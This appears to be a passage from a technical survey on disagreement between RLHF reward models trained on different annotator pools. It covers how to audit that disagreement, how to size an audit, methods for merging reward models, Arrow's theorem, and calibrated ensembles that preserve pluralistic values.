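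A developer can estimate ambiguity with a small number of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set came close to the result from roughly two million, provided the set covered the important sources of variation, including the training data. Five reward models that differed only in their seeds would not be enough, because they would all share the same training data.

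The adaptation has a serious weakness because Marx and colleagues compare models that are almost equally accurate, but accuracy on a trade-off prompt depends on whose labels count as correct. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) also defines the competing models by their error relative to a reference model, with a tolerance that depends on the application. For reward models, it is simpler to include every model the system uses, whatever its score.

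Counting changed choices also gives a reversal between nearly tied answers as much weight as a large one. Hsu and Calmon's alternative, Rashomon Capacity, measures how far apart the models' probabilities are. For a choice between two answers, it runs from 1, when all models give the same probabilities, to 2, when one model is certain of one answer and another is certain of the other. It is about 1.0002 for the 0.49 and 0.51 example, and about 1.07 for the two original café models, which gave the frank answer a 73% and a 38% chance. Users can still see a difference when the value is low, because best-of-n selection turns even a tiny reversal into a different answer.

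### Designing an audit

The 40-model experiment described earlier would separate the causes of disagreement. An audit has the narrower purpose of checking the reward models a system already uses.

The measurement begins with a few hundred prompts, about half of which involve trade-offs between values, such as frankness against comfort or caution against usefulness. A language model can write answers that favour each side, and auditors should keep these similar in length because reward models tend to favour longer answers. Extracting features from the preference datasets can help auditors choose which values to include.

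The audit also needs answers from the policies now in use, because answers written before training would understate the disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models ranked summaries less similarly the longer a policy trained on one model's scores, especially under a weak KL penalty.

Luo and colleagues' method of choosing answer pairs is good for finding what two models disagree about, but not for measuring how often they disagree, because it selects extreme cases. Some of those cases will be extreme by chance. Auditors can allow for this by using one set of trained models to choose the pairs and another set, trained with different seeds, to measure the disagreement.

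A test set with many trade-offs also overstates how often users are affected. If two models disagree on 40% of trade-off pairs and 5% of ordinary ones, they will disagree on 22.5% of a test set with equal numbers of each. If only 5% of real requests involve trade-offs, they will disagree on about 7% of requests overall. The 40% is worth reporting alongside the 7%, because the disagreements over trade-offs may mostly affect people asking for personal advice.

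Every reward model then scores every answer. For the chance baseline, the developer retrains each model several times on its original data with different random seeds. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours on four graphics processors to train one reward model with 2 billion parameters, so training ten complete models would take about three weeks on the same machine. Their shortcut of training only the output layers took seven hours, but it may understate the disagreement due to chance.

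*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model ranks four answers in the same order when the prompt is paraphrased. If the order often changes, some of the model's disagreement with other models probably doesn't come from a difference in values.

A human baseline shows how much people in the same pool disagree, but comparing individuals can hide a difference between pools. In the earlier example, where 60% of one pool and 40% of the other prefer the frank answer, two random people disagree 48% of the time if they are from the same pool and 52% if they are from different pools. Auditors should therefore compare the share of each pool that chooses an answer, and split each pool at random to see how much that share varies by chance.

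Finally, the auditors should break the results down by value and topic and record which value each model favours in each reversal, as in the 40-model experiment. In 100 reversals between frankness and warmth, chance alone would usually make model A favour frankness 40 to 60 times. If it did so 75 times, the difference would almost certainly be systematic, even if the disagreement rate were barely above the baseline.

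### Why both pools must label the same answers

The scores of two reward models can show that the models differ. Finding out whether either model represents its annotators also requires both groups of annotators to judge the same answers.

| | Reward models agree | Reward models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Pools agree | No sign of a problem | At least one model has misrepresented its pool |
| Pools disagree | At least one model has misrepresented its pool | The models may reflect a real difference in values |

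Without new labels, an audit can't distinguish the rows of this table. It would also miss the case in the lower left, where the models agree only because one group's preferences have disappeared.

The original training labels cannot replace new labels from both annotator pools, because the pools may have judged different prompts and the reward models may have memorised the annotators' choices. Both pools should also work from the same instructions.

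With the new labels, auditors can check each model against each pool. Suppose that on every trade-off pair 60% of pool A chooses one answer and 60% of pool B chooses the other. If each model has learned its own pool's majority preference perfectly, the rates of agreement with individual labels are:

| | Labels from pool A | Labels from pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% |

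This crossed pattern is good evidence that each model learned its own pool's values. If model B were just noisy, it would match both pools about 50% of the time. If both models matched pool A better, model B would not have learned pool B's preferences. Low accuracy on trade-offs isn't necessarily a fault, because no reward model could do better than 60% when annotators are this divided.

### How many prompts and labels?

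A standard formula gives a rough sample size for comparing two percentages:

n ≈ 7.8 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent observations each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

If models from different pools disagree on 24% of trade-off pairs and the baseline rate is 18%, detecting the difference takes about 720 pairs, each from a separate prompt. Using all six pairs from four answers to each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed, but by less than a factor of six because pairs from the same prompt tend to give similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the audit needs about 1,800 pairs from 300 prompts. Adding prompts doesn't make up for having too few trained models, because one unusual model can distort the results on every prompt.

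Human labels are the larger expense. An auditor would need about 95 people from each pool to show that the pools differ 60% to 40% on one pair of answers. Repeating this for hundreds of pairs is impractical, but combining pairs that test the same value makes the labeling manageable.

Suppose pool A chooses the franker answer 60% of the time across many pairs and pool B 50% of the time. The formula gives about 385 judgements per pool if each comes from a different person. If each person judges 20 pairs and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, each pool needs about 1,100 judgements from 56 people. Testing six values with a correspondingly stricter significance level would take roughly 10,000 judgements per pool. That is a lot for an academic study but far fewer than the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. Detecting a difference half as large would take about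 four times as many judgements.

### Do the answers that users receive change?

The last step is to swap the reward model and compare the answers that the system would give. This is easy with best-of-n selection, because the auditors can save the candidate answers to each prompt, score them with each reward model, and count the prompts on which the highest-scoring answer changes. Since the candidates are fixed, sampling can't cause any of the changes.

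When the reward models have trained separate policies, comparing the policies' answers can be misleading because even one policy often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) shows this problem in a related setting, where researchers sort training problems by how well a model does on them over repeated attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, models trained with different seeds produced noticeably different sets of problems, but sampling new attempts from one unchanged model reproduced about 81% of that disagreement. With 128 attempts, the share was still about 74%, though this figure comes from a single pair of seeds.

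Auditors should sample each policy many times in fresh chats and compare how often each one gives a certain kind of answer, such as a frank one. This is much more sensitive than counting mismatches between individual answers. Suppose one policy is frank 60% of the time and another 50%. Their answers differ 50% of the time, but two answers from the same policy differ 49% of the time on average, so counting mismatches shows only a 1-point difference. Comparing the rates of frankness shows the full 10-point gap, which about 385 answers from each policy would be enough to detect.

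People from both pools should judge which answers are frank, without knowing which policy wrote them, because a single judge might share one pool's idea of frankness. If the reward models disagree but the policies behave alike, as can happen when the starting policy almost always gives the same answer, the auditors should repeat the test after any update to the starting policy.

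## Can the reward models be reconciled into one set of values?

A developer can always merge several reward models into one, which gives every answer a single score and stops the system's priorities from changing between requests. Merging works well when the models disagree because some of them are wrong, but when they disagree because their annotators want different things, every method of merging involves deciding how much each group's preferences count. Developers can easily make that decision by accident. These methods address the third of the four conditions, since the system no longer has several reward models to use interchangeably. No known experiment has merged reward models trained on separate groups of real annotators and then asked both groups to judge the result.

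### Averaging, and the problem of scale

Suppose model A gives answer X a score of 1 and answer Y a score of 0, while model B gives X a 0 and Y a 0.6. X averages 0.5 and Y averages 0.3, so X wins. Doubling model B's scores raises Y's average to 0.6, so Y wins, although both models still rank the answers as before.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling a reward model's scores changes the percentage of annotators predicted to choose each option. Model A's scores imply that 73% of its annotators would choose X, and model B's imply that 65% of its annotators would choose Y. Doubling model B's scores would raise the 65% to 77%, which describes a different pool of annotators. If each model's percentages match the choices of its own annotators, the two sets of scores share a scale and a plain average of them is meaningful.

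But that scale measures how lopsided a pool's choices are, which depends on how careful the annotators are as well as how strongly they hold their views. If 40% of the judgements in model A's pool were replaced by coin flips, the share choosing X would fall from 73% to 64%, and the gap between model A's scores would shrink from 1 to 0.57. Y would then have the higher average score, even though nobody's values had changed. Training choices also affect the scale; keeping only the majority's label for each pair, for instance, exaggerates the gaps.

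Developers can normalise the scores before averaging them, but different methods give different winners. Dividing each model's scores by their spread on the prompt in question makes the two gaps equal, so X and Y tie, and a pool that barely prefers Y counts as much as one that strongly prefers X. Dividing by a model's typical spread over thousands of prompts preserves the difference between weak and strong preferences, but it assumes that both pools have equally strong preferences on average, and the result depends on which prompts are included. Developers can also rescale each model until its percentages match new choices by its own pool. This restores the Bradley–Terry meaning of the scores, which still reflect annotators' carelessness as well as their preferences. RLAR's test averaged raw scores without any of these adjustments.

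### What ensembles fix

Averaging is best justified when the models' disagreements are errors, as in the 2023 ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues. When an ensemble's members had separately pretrained base models, the resulting summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. When the members shared a base model, the figure was 87.3%, only 2 points better than with a typical single model. The rule for combining the scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or nearly the best, and the minimum did worse overall.

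Ensembles failed to correct several faults because every member shared them. Besides the excess of lists, training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries and of the longest passage they shared with the source, though annotators had shown only a slight preference for either. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a heavily trained policy produces answers unlike any the annotators judged, and that all the members make the same errors in scoring them.

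This makes it harder to choose base models for reward models trained on separate annotator pools. Using different base models makes the reward models less likely to share errors, but the comparisons of Llama and Gemma showed that reward models also inherit values from their base models. Averaging reward models built on different base models could therefore include preferences that neither pool expressed.

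More recent evidence is less favourable to plain averages. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions, using other language models as judges to score its answers against written rubrics. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the policy trained on the average of two judges' ratings scored 0.307. Policies trained with each judge alone scored 0.296 and 0.338, so averaging did worse than using the better judge alone.

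### Rules that penalise disagreement

Cautious rules mark an answer down if any model scores it poorly. The simplest gives each answer the lowest of its scores, which *DMoERM* (2024) describes as a conservative estimate and uses as a baseline. Another rule that Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. With two models, the two rules give the same result, because the standard deviation is half the gap between the scores, and subtracting it from the mean leaves the lower score.

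Both rules treat a high score from only one model as a probable mistake. But if the models represent two groups of people, the rules give each group a veto. In the poem example, one reward model favours candour and the other favours gentleness, so the candid and gentle answers each score 2 with one model and 0 with the other, an average of 1. Suppose both models score the compromise 0.8. With a β of 3, a policy trained on the lowest scores would give the compromise 85% of the time, while one trained on the averages would give it 22%. Under the lowest-score rule, even a bland answer that scored 0.1 with both models would beat the candid and gentle answers.

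Banerjee and colleagues apply the penalty during policy training. They multiply the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of the models' scores, so the policy is penalized more for moving away from the starting policy where the models disagree. They assume that each score equals one true reward plus independent random noise. Under that assumption, they prove for a simplified version of the method that the policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the starting policy. In a simulation with three answers, the chance of ending up worse fell from 39% to 0.15%. They also trained 80 policies with each method for several combinations of policy and reward model, and the rewards varied less among policies trained with their method. However, their method improves the policy less than ordinary training does when the original scores are right.

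Some of these tests deliberately used disagreement between people as the noise. Banerjee and colleagues told a language model to represent a diverse population and to return a wide range of scores for a text if people would disagree about it. They then treated the middle of the range as the true reward. If half the population would give a text 90 and the other half 10, its true reward would be 50, even though nobody would give it that score.

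Liu and colleagues go further and discard disputed answers. When two judges' ratings differ by more than a threshold, their method replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers to the same prompt. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so the disputed answer has no effect on training. Adding this rule to a plain average of the judges' ratings raised the HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347 while discarding only about 5% of answers. With a different pair of judges and a weighting that favours the more confident judge, the score reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best of five single judges.

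The size of the gain is uncertain. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the plain average scored 0.314. Discarding 5% of answers raised the score to 0.330, but discarding 2% lowered it to 0.273 and 9% to 0.301. Nothing in the method predicts such an uneven pattern, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of it. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold using prompts from the same test they report results on. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for which they trained each policy five times, the method scored 0.412, against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that is not statistically significant.

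Discarding disputed answers would also affect values. For the poem, the two reward models disagree about the candid and gentle answers and agree about the compromise. The rule would give all three answers the same reward, so training would not change how often the policy gives each one. The policy's earlier training would determine those frequencies, and neither group of annotators would have any influence. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could also remove cases in which one judge notices a safety problem that the others miss. Ali and colleagues found that minority ratings helped to reduce toxicity, which is another reason to be cautious about discarding disputed answers.

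### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply an egalitarian rule to the whole policy instead of to single answers. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

smallest of the groups' average rewards − KL(π, π₀) / β

At each training step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, and updates the policy to raise that score. A policy can satisfy this rule by favoring different groups in different answers. A rule based on each answer's lowest score does not allow this. The rules compare as follows for the poem, with the compromise at 0.8 and a β of 3.

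| Rule | Candid | Gentle | Compromise | If the gentleness model's scores were all 5 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 39% | 39% | 22% | No change |
| Lowest score for each answer | 8% | 8% | 85% | Gentle answer 97% of the time |
| Max-min over groups | 39% | 39% | 22% | Gentle answer 97% of the time |

Max-min training matches averaging here only because the two models' scores mirror each other. Its main weakness, shown in the last column, is that it has to compare the levels of different models' scores to find the worst-off group, and Bradley–Terry training leaves those levels arbitrary. If one model gives every answer a lower score than the other models do, its group always looks worst off, and training optimizes only for that group's preferences. Developers can avoid this by choosing a zero point for each group, such as the average score of the starting policy's answers,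 but that choice affects which group counts as worst off.

The method can also work when nobody knows which annotators belong together. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on its own annotators' choices, and repeat. In tests where GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups, the procedure sorted every annotator correctly by the fourth round.

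For one pair of simulated groups, the max-min policy's answers beat those of the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained with a single reward model, on equal numbers of annotators from both groups, had win rates of 56.0% and 52.0%. When one group was ten times as large, the single-reward policy's win rates were 55.1% for the larger group and 45.1% for the smaller. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of several points could be chance. One answer could also often satisfy both simulated groups. A small real group whose preferences are hard to satisfy could determine the max-min policy's behaviour for everyone.

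### Merging the models or their data

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the models' parameters instead of their scores. It fine-tunes several reward models and averages each parameter across them, which produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one reward model. This works because a network partway between two others usually still performs well if both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The method therefore can't merge a model built on Llama with one built on Gemma.

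Averaging parameters doesn't avoid the problem of scale. If two reward models share everything except a linear output layer, averaging their parameters gives exactly the average of their scores, so the model with larger scores still has more influence. Ramé and colleagues designed the method to reduce reward hacking and tested it on summaries. In the trade publication Search Engine Journal, Roger Montti quotes them acknowledging that it does not remove all "biases inherent in the preference data".

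A more direct method is to pool all the comparisons and train a new reward model on them. The pool that supplied more comparisons then has more influence, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that this effect sets in quickly:

| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
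| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

An accuracy below 50% means the model ranks answers against the smaller group's wishes more often than with them. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the move to a ratio of 2 to 1, so a group doesn't have to be tiny for pooled training to override it.

Giving each annotator pool equal weight in training removes the advantage of larger pools. Weighting the answers can also correct a distortion in Borda counts, where each near-duplicate answer counts as another opponent. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes weights that keep duplicates from gaining extra influence. With these weights, the fitted scores follow a weighted average of each answer's win rates against the others.

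Cleaning the pooled data can again remove the smaller group's preferences. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), two reward models train side by side. In every batch, each model drops the 20% to 30% of comparisons that it predicts worst and passes the rest to the other model to learn from. When the researchers deliberately flipped 40% of the training labels, this filter raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4%. Dropping flipped labels helps because they are errors, but the filter has no way to separate errors from sincere minority preferences. If 80% of the labels on trade-off pairs come from one group and 20% from a group that always prefers the opposite, the fifth of the labels that a model predicts worst will be the smaller group's.

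### Checking both models against the same data

Instead of weighting two models, a developer can test them where they disagree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, consider predictions such as the chance that a particular person will be arrested in the next 18 months. Two models may give the same person very different chances, and nobody can observe the true chance, because the event either happens or doesn't. But if the models differ about many people, the outcomes for those people as a group can show that at least one model is wrong. The Reconcile algorithm uses this to correct the models:

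1. Find the cases on which the two predictions differ by more than a tolerance ε.
2. Separate the cases where model A's prediction is higher from those where model B's is higher.
3. In each of these groups, compare both models' average predictions with the share of cases in which the event happened. The averages differ by more than ε, so they can't both be right.
4. Take the model and group with the most serious error, and shift that model's predictions for that group by the size of the error.
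5. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of all cases.

Each correction lowers the corrected model's Brier score (its average squared error) by at least αε²/16. The process therefore ends after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds, where B₁ and B₂ are the two models' initial Brier scores.

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm 4,517 times on pairs of similarly accurate models, using five public datasets on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. With ε at 0.2 and α at 0.05, it finished in one to seven rounds, though the maximum given by the formula averaged about 2,800. Disagreements larger than the tolerance almost always disappeared, and the models' errors generally fell.

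Merging more than two models means reconciling them one after another, and the order affects the result. On one dataset, two orders gave final errors of 0.155 and 0.146. This method was more accurate than a majority vote, but a plain average did better on the one dataset where the models predicted a quantity instead of a category. The method's main advantage was resistance to bad models. Replacing two or three models with random guesses made a majority vote inaccurate, while sequential reconciliation stayed accurate as long as one good model remained.

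The algorithm could also apply to reward models, which predict the chance that an annotator will choose one answer over another. Suppose two models are trained on the same pool with different seeds. For a large set of similar pairs, one predicts that 73% of annotators will choose the frank answer, and the other predicts 38%. In new judgements from the pool, the share is 60%. The 38% is further off, so the algorithm raises it to 60%. The models now differ by 13 points, which is within the tolerance of 20. Correcting pairs separately can create cycles, as routing can, so turning the corrected percentages back into scores would take another step.

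Now suppose the two models are trained on separate pools of annotators, and each predicts its own pool perfectly: 65% of the first pool choose the frank answer, and 35% of the second do. Checking both models against the first pool's judgements would raise the second model's prediction to 65%. Using the second pool's judgements would lower the first model's prediction to 35%, and an equal mixture would pull both predictions towards 50%. The algorithm would be working correctly in all three cases. Roth and colleagues prove that two parties will reach agreement if they "agree on the data", but here the dispute is over whose judgements to use as the data. Reconcile can correct errors about one population's preferences, but it can't determine which population's preferences to use.

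### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, explains why no formula can make that choice neutrally. Its best-known result is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out its conditions. Arrow wanted a rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one that would:

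- work for any combination of individual rankings
- produce a complete ranking without cycles
- rank A above B if every individual does
- rank A against B using only how individuals rank A against B, whatever they think of other options.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the collective ranking puts A above B whenever one particular individual does. Groups can still make reasonable decisions without a dictator, but their rule must violate at least one of the conditions.

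For a merged reward model, the voters could be the annotators or the separate reward models. The merged model has to rank answers without cycles because its scores are numbers, and few people would want to give up unanimity. Developers could relax the requirement to handle every combination of voters' rankings if the answers could be placed on a single scale, say from blunt to gentle, and each voter preferred answers closer to their own favourite point. Majority voting among an odd number of voters would then meet the other conditions. Answers that differ in several values at once are unlikely to fit this pattern.

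In practice, the condition about other options is the one that fails. Ordinary training tends to follow the Borda count, which violates this condition, so the number of vague answers could determine whether the frank or the warm answer about the café came first. Always using the same reward model would make that model a dictator in Arrow's sense. Using the models interchangeably avoids a permanent dictator because a different model determines the ranking for each request, but it produces no collective ranking.

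Once a developer relaxes that condition, many rules become possible, and they can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules each put a different option first. The Borda count gives the order C, B, A. Instant run-off, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority in it, gives B, C, A.

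Reward models produce scores as well as rankings, which can avoid Arrow's theorem only if a point represents the same strength of preference in each model. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's conclusion still holds when people report how strong their preferences are, as long as nobody can compare those strengths between people. A developer who normalises the scores before averaging them is therefore deciding how strong one group's preferences are relative to another's.

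### Preserving what everyone agrees on

A merged reward model should at least preserve the preferences that all annotators share. A linear model, which scores an answer as a weighted sum of fixed features, can reverse even those. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) examined whether training such models meets two requirements. Unanimity requires the model to respect every preference that all annotators share. Majority consistency requires training to produce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's choices contain no cycles and a linear model can represent that ranking. Bradley–Terry training can fail both requirements, even when every annotator compares every pair.

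*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limited budget. Its simplest example has only one annotator. In the version below, the two features, frankness and warmth, are measured relative to answer B, and the annotator gives them weights of 0.1 and 1 respectively.

| Answer | Frankness | Warmth | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
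| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The annotator ranks the answers A, C, B. Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. Answer A is much franker than the others, so training puts nearly all the weight on frankness to predict A's two wins confidently. Answer C then scores about −0.01 and falls below B, even though the only annotator prefers C to B. With several annotators, a limit on the weights can arise without being imposed, because large weights increase the training loss whenever some annotators chose the other answer.

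Hollender and Kraiczy prove that models more flexible than linear ones can also violate unanimity, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. The proofs use specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often a large reward model would fail. A second result is that linear models can satisfy unanimity if the comparisons cover every way answers can differ, each equally often, and the differences are equally large, though the models may still fail majority consistency. Real datasets are not this balanced, but developers could bring them closer by collecting more comparisons of differences that annotators have rarely judged.

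Ge and colleagues' remedy replaces the usual training with a voting rule. Starting from the top of the ranking, each position goes to the remaining answer with the highest Copeland score that a linear model could place there without contradicting a preference that all annotators share. The rule assumes that a linear model could reproduce each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption by letting each answer's score depart from the linear formula. They look for the smallest total departure that lets the scores respect every unanimous preference, as well as the majority preferences left after removing enough to break any cycles.

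The departures exist only for answers in the training data, so only the linear part can score new answers. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also designed a version whose linear part satisfies more of these preferences by itself. On a dataset with individual annotators' labels, this version violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than Bradley–Terry training did, so most of the violations remained.

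These requirements protect preferences that the annotator pools share, such as a liking for answers that are both frank and warm. They help little on a trade-off prompt where two equally large pools want opposite answers, because the pools share no preference there and neither is a majority.

### Does a written standard remove the disagreement?

A developer could instead write down how to handle trade-offs and have one team of adjudicators label all the data by that standard. With a single reward model trained on that team's labels, standards would no longer switch between requests. Anthropic's Constitutional AI similarly has a language model compare answers according to written principles. But Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide who contributes to the principles. They quote Anthropic's researchers as saying they chose their original principles "in a fairly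 ad-hoc way".

The principles in a standard can also conflict. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so that helpfulness and harmlessness each favour one answer in every pair. Combining the principles raises the same problems as combining people's preferences. An answer could even score higher than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

People can also disagree about how to interpret the standard. Suppose adjudicators must favour answers that are honest about serious risks and kind to the user. They could still disagree about whether the warm answer about the café, which mentions the flaws only in passing, is honest enough, which was the original disagreement. A more specific rule, such as requiring the first paragraph to name any threat to the user's savings, would settle this, but only because whoever wrote it had already chosen frankness.

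Even detailed standards leave judges a lot of room to differ. Liu and colleagues trained policies with five judges that used the same rubrics, which list weighted criteria for each question. The policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores was about as large as the lowest-scoring policy's gain from training. The policies also differed in how long their answers were. On 1,000 of the prompts, 97% of the answers from the policy trained with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 4,000 characters, compared with 16% for the policy trained with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

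Some of this spread may come from chance or from differences in the judges' abilities. The judges also gave each answer one overall rating, so they had to balance the criteria themselves. Adjudicators who ruled on each criterion separately would have less room for interpretation. A formula with fixed weights could then combine their rulings, though choosing the weights would also be a value judgement.

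A developer could measure how much disagreement a standard removes by having two teams label the same trade-off pairs, first without the standard and then with it. If the teams' majorities differed on 30% of pairs without it and on 10% with it, the standard would have settled about two thirds of the conflicts, and the developer could use the remaining ones to find the passages that need rewriting. One team isn't enough for this test, because its labels could be perfectly consistent even if nobody else would read the standard the same way.

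## When should the differences be kept, and who decides?

Keeping several sets of values is worthwhile when people really want different things, no single answer satisfies them all, and each person can get the values they want. A developer who does this still has several reward models but no longer uses them interchangeably, so the proposals in this section concern the third of the four conditions. Researchers have tested these proposals mostly on benchmarks and simulated users. No known study has given people the policy trained on their own annotator pool and asked whether they prefer it to a merged one. Who should decide which values apply depends on what the annotators' judgements are for.

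### What merging costs

In the poem example, one group values candour and the other gentleness. Users who always get their own group's policy receive answers that score 1.90 by that group's standards, compared with 1.35 from the averaged policy. Neither group is mistaken and neither gains from the other's loss, so merging the models makes both groups worse off.

This argument assumes that the system sends each user to the right policy. A user who reaches the wrong one gets 0.28, so separate policies beat the averaged one only if the system picks correctly for at least 66% of users. The threshold depends on how good the available compromise is. If both models scored the compromise 0.8 instead of 1.5, the averaged policy would give each group 0.96 and the threshold would fall to 48%, so even sending users to a policy at random would do slightly better than averaging.

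The differences also have to reflect values rather than rating habits or mistakes. *PEBS* (2026) deals with annotators who use the same rating scale differently, for instance by giving every answer high marks. It estimates each person's habits, pulls the estimates towards the average, and corrects the ratings, so these annotators don't need separate policies. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean that one annotator misread the post. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in the PluriHarms ratings varied gradually from person to person, with no distinct cluster of unreliable people, so removing a few bad annotators would not solve the problem.

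### Matching the models to the votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a standard for keeping disagreement faithfully. For every pair of answers, the share of reward models that prefer one answer should match the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer the frank answer about the café, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

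average of (p̂(x, y₁, y₂) − p*(x, y₁, y₂))² ≤ ε

Here p* is the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂, p̂ is the combined weight of the reward models that score y₁ higher, and the average is over prompts and pairs of answers from the starting policy.

A small ensemble can meet this standard. Halpern and colleagues prove that 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, are enough for any number of people or prompts. The proof works like an opinion poll. Suppose k people are chosen at random, and each gets a reward model that reproduces all their choices. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points with 25 models and about 18 with eight.

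Nobody knows all of a person's preferences, so the proof shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find one. Finding a perfect one is hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares. For m answers, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 models are enough, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find them in time polynomial in m. This result concerns perfect calibration in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good approximations.

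Vote shares also can't reveal which groups produced them. Consider two populations that rank a frank, a balanced and a warm answer:

| | Half the people rank them | The other half rank them |
|---|---|---|
| First population | Frank, balanced, warm | Warm, balanced, frank |
| Second population | Balanced, frank, warm | Warm, frank, balanced |

Votes on every pair of answers split 50 to 50 in both populations, so an ensemble fitted to the second population's votes could consist of two models with the first population's rankings. The ensemble would be perfectly calibrated, but best-of-n selection from the three answers would never choose the balanced answer, which half of the second population likes best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest collecting rankings or choices from larger sets. Recording who made each choice would also distinguish the two populations, if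 people judged more than one pair. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that preference data often lack such labels.

Keeping one reward model per supplier does not guarantee calibration, meaning that the share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 90% of one pool and 70% of another pool of the same size prefer the frank answer, both models will score it higher, even though only 80% of all the annotators prefer it. Neither model will represent the other 20%.

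### Eight models on four datasets

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble by training one model at a time. They train the first on vote shares instead of the majority's choice, and each later model on the errors the ensemble still makes. After each addition, they recalculate all the weights. They trained eight models on each of four datasets, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

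| Dataset | Answer pairs | Judgements per pair | Average share in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated judgements) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On new prompts, two to four models matched the votes better than any single model could, and the gains levelled off at about six. But this comparison favours using several models because each model's vote goes entirely to one answer. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, a single model has a squared error of at least 0.16, while two equally weighted models that disagree have an error of only 0.01. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60% split, though best-of-n selection with that model would still give everyone the majority's answer.

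The models in each ensemble ranked answers differently, but so did Eisenstein and colleagues' models when only their random seeds differed. Halpern and colleagues used best-of-n selection instead of trained policies, so their experiments don't show what users would think of the results.

A calibrated ensemble also reproduces annotators' mistakes. Suppose everyone prefers the frank answer, but 20% of them vote for the warm one by mistake. To match the votes, models with 20% of the ensemble's weight would have to prefer the warm answer. A system that picked models in proportion to their weight would then use those models for 20% of its requests, even though nobody prefers the warm answer.

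Some models in a calibrated ensemble may hold extreme views. Halpern and colleagues measure how often a model disagrees with a random person about a random pair, and prove that developers can remove the worst outliers with a limited loss of calibration. However, a dangerous view and a merely unpopular one can score the same on this measure. Suppose 10% of people always want the opposite of what the other 90% want. A model of the minority disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, nine times as often as a model of the majority. If the developer removed every model that disagreed more than eight times as often as the one that disagreed least, no model would represent the minority, yet the ensemble's squared error would rise by only 0.01.

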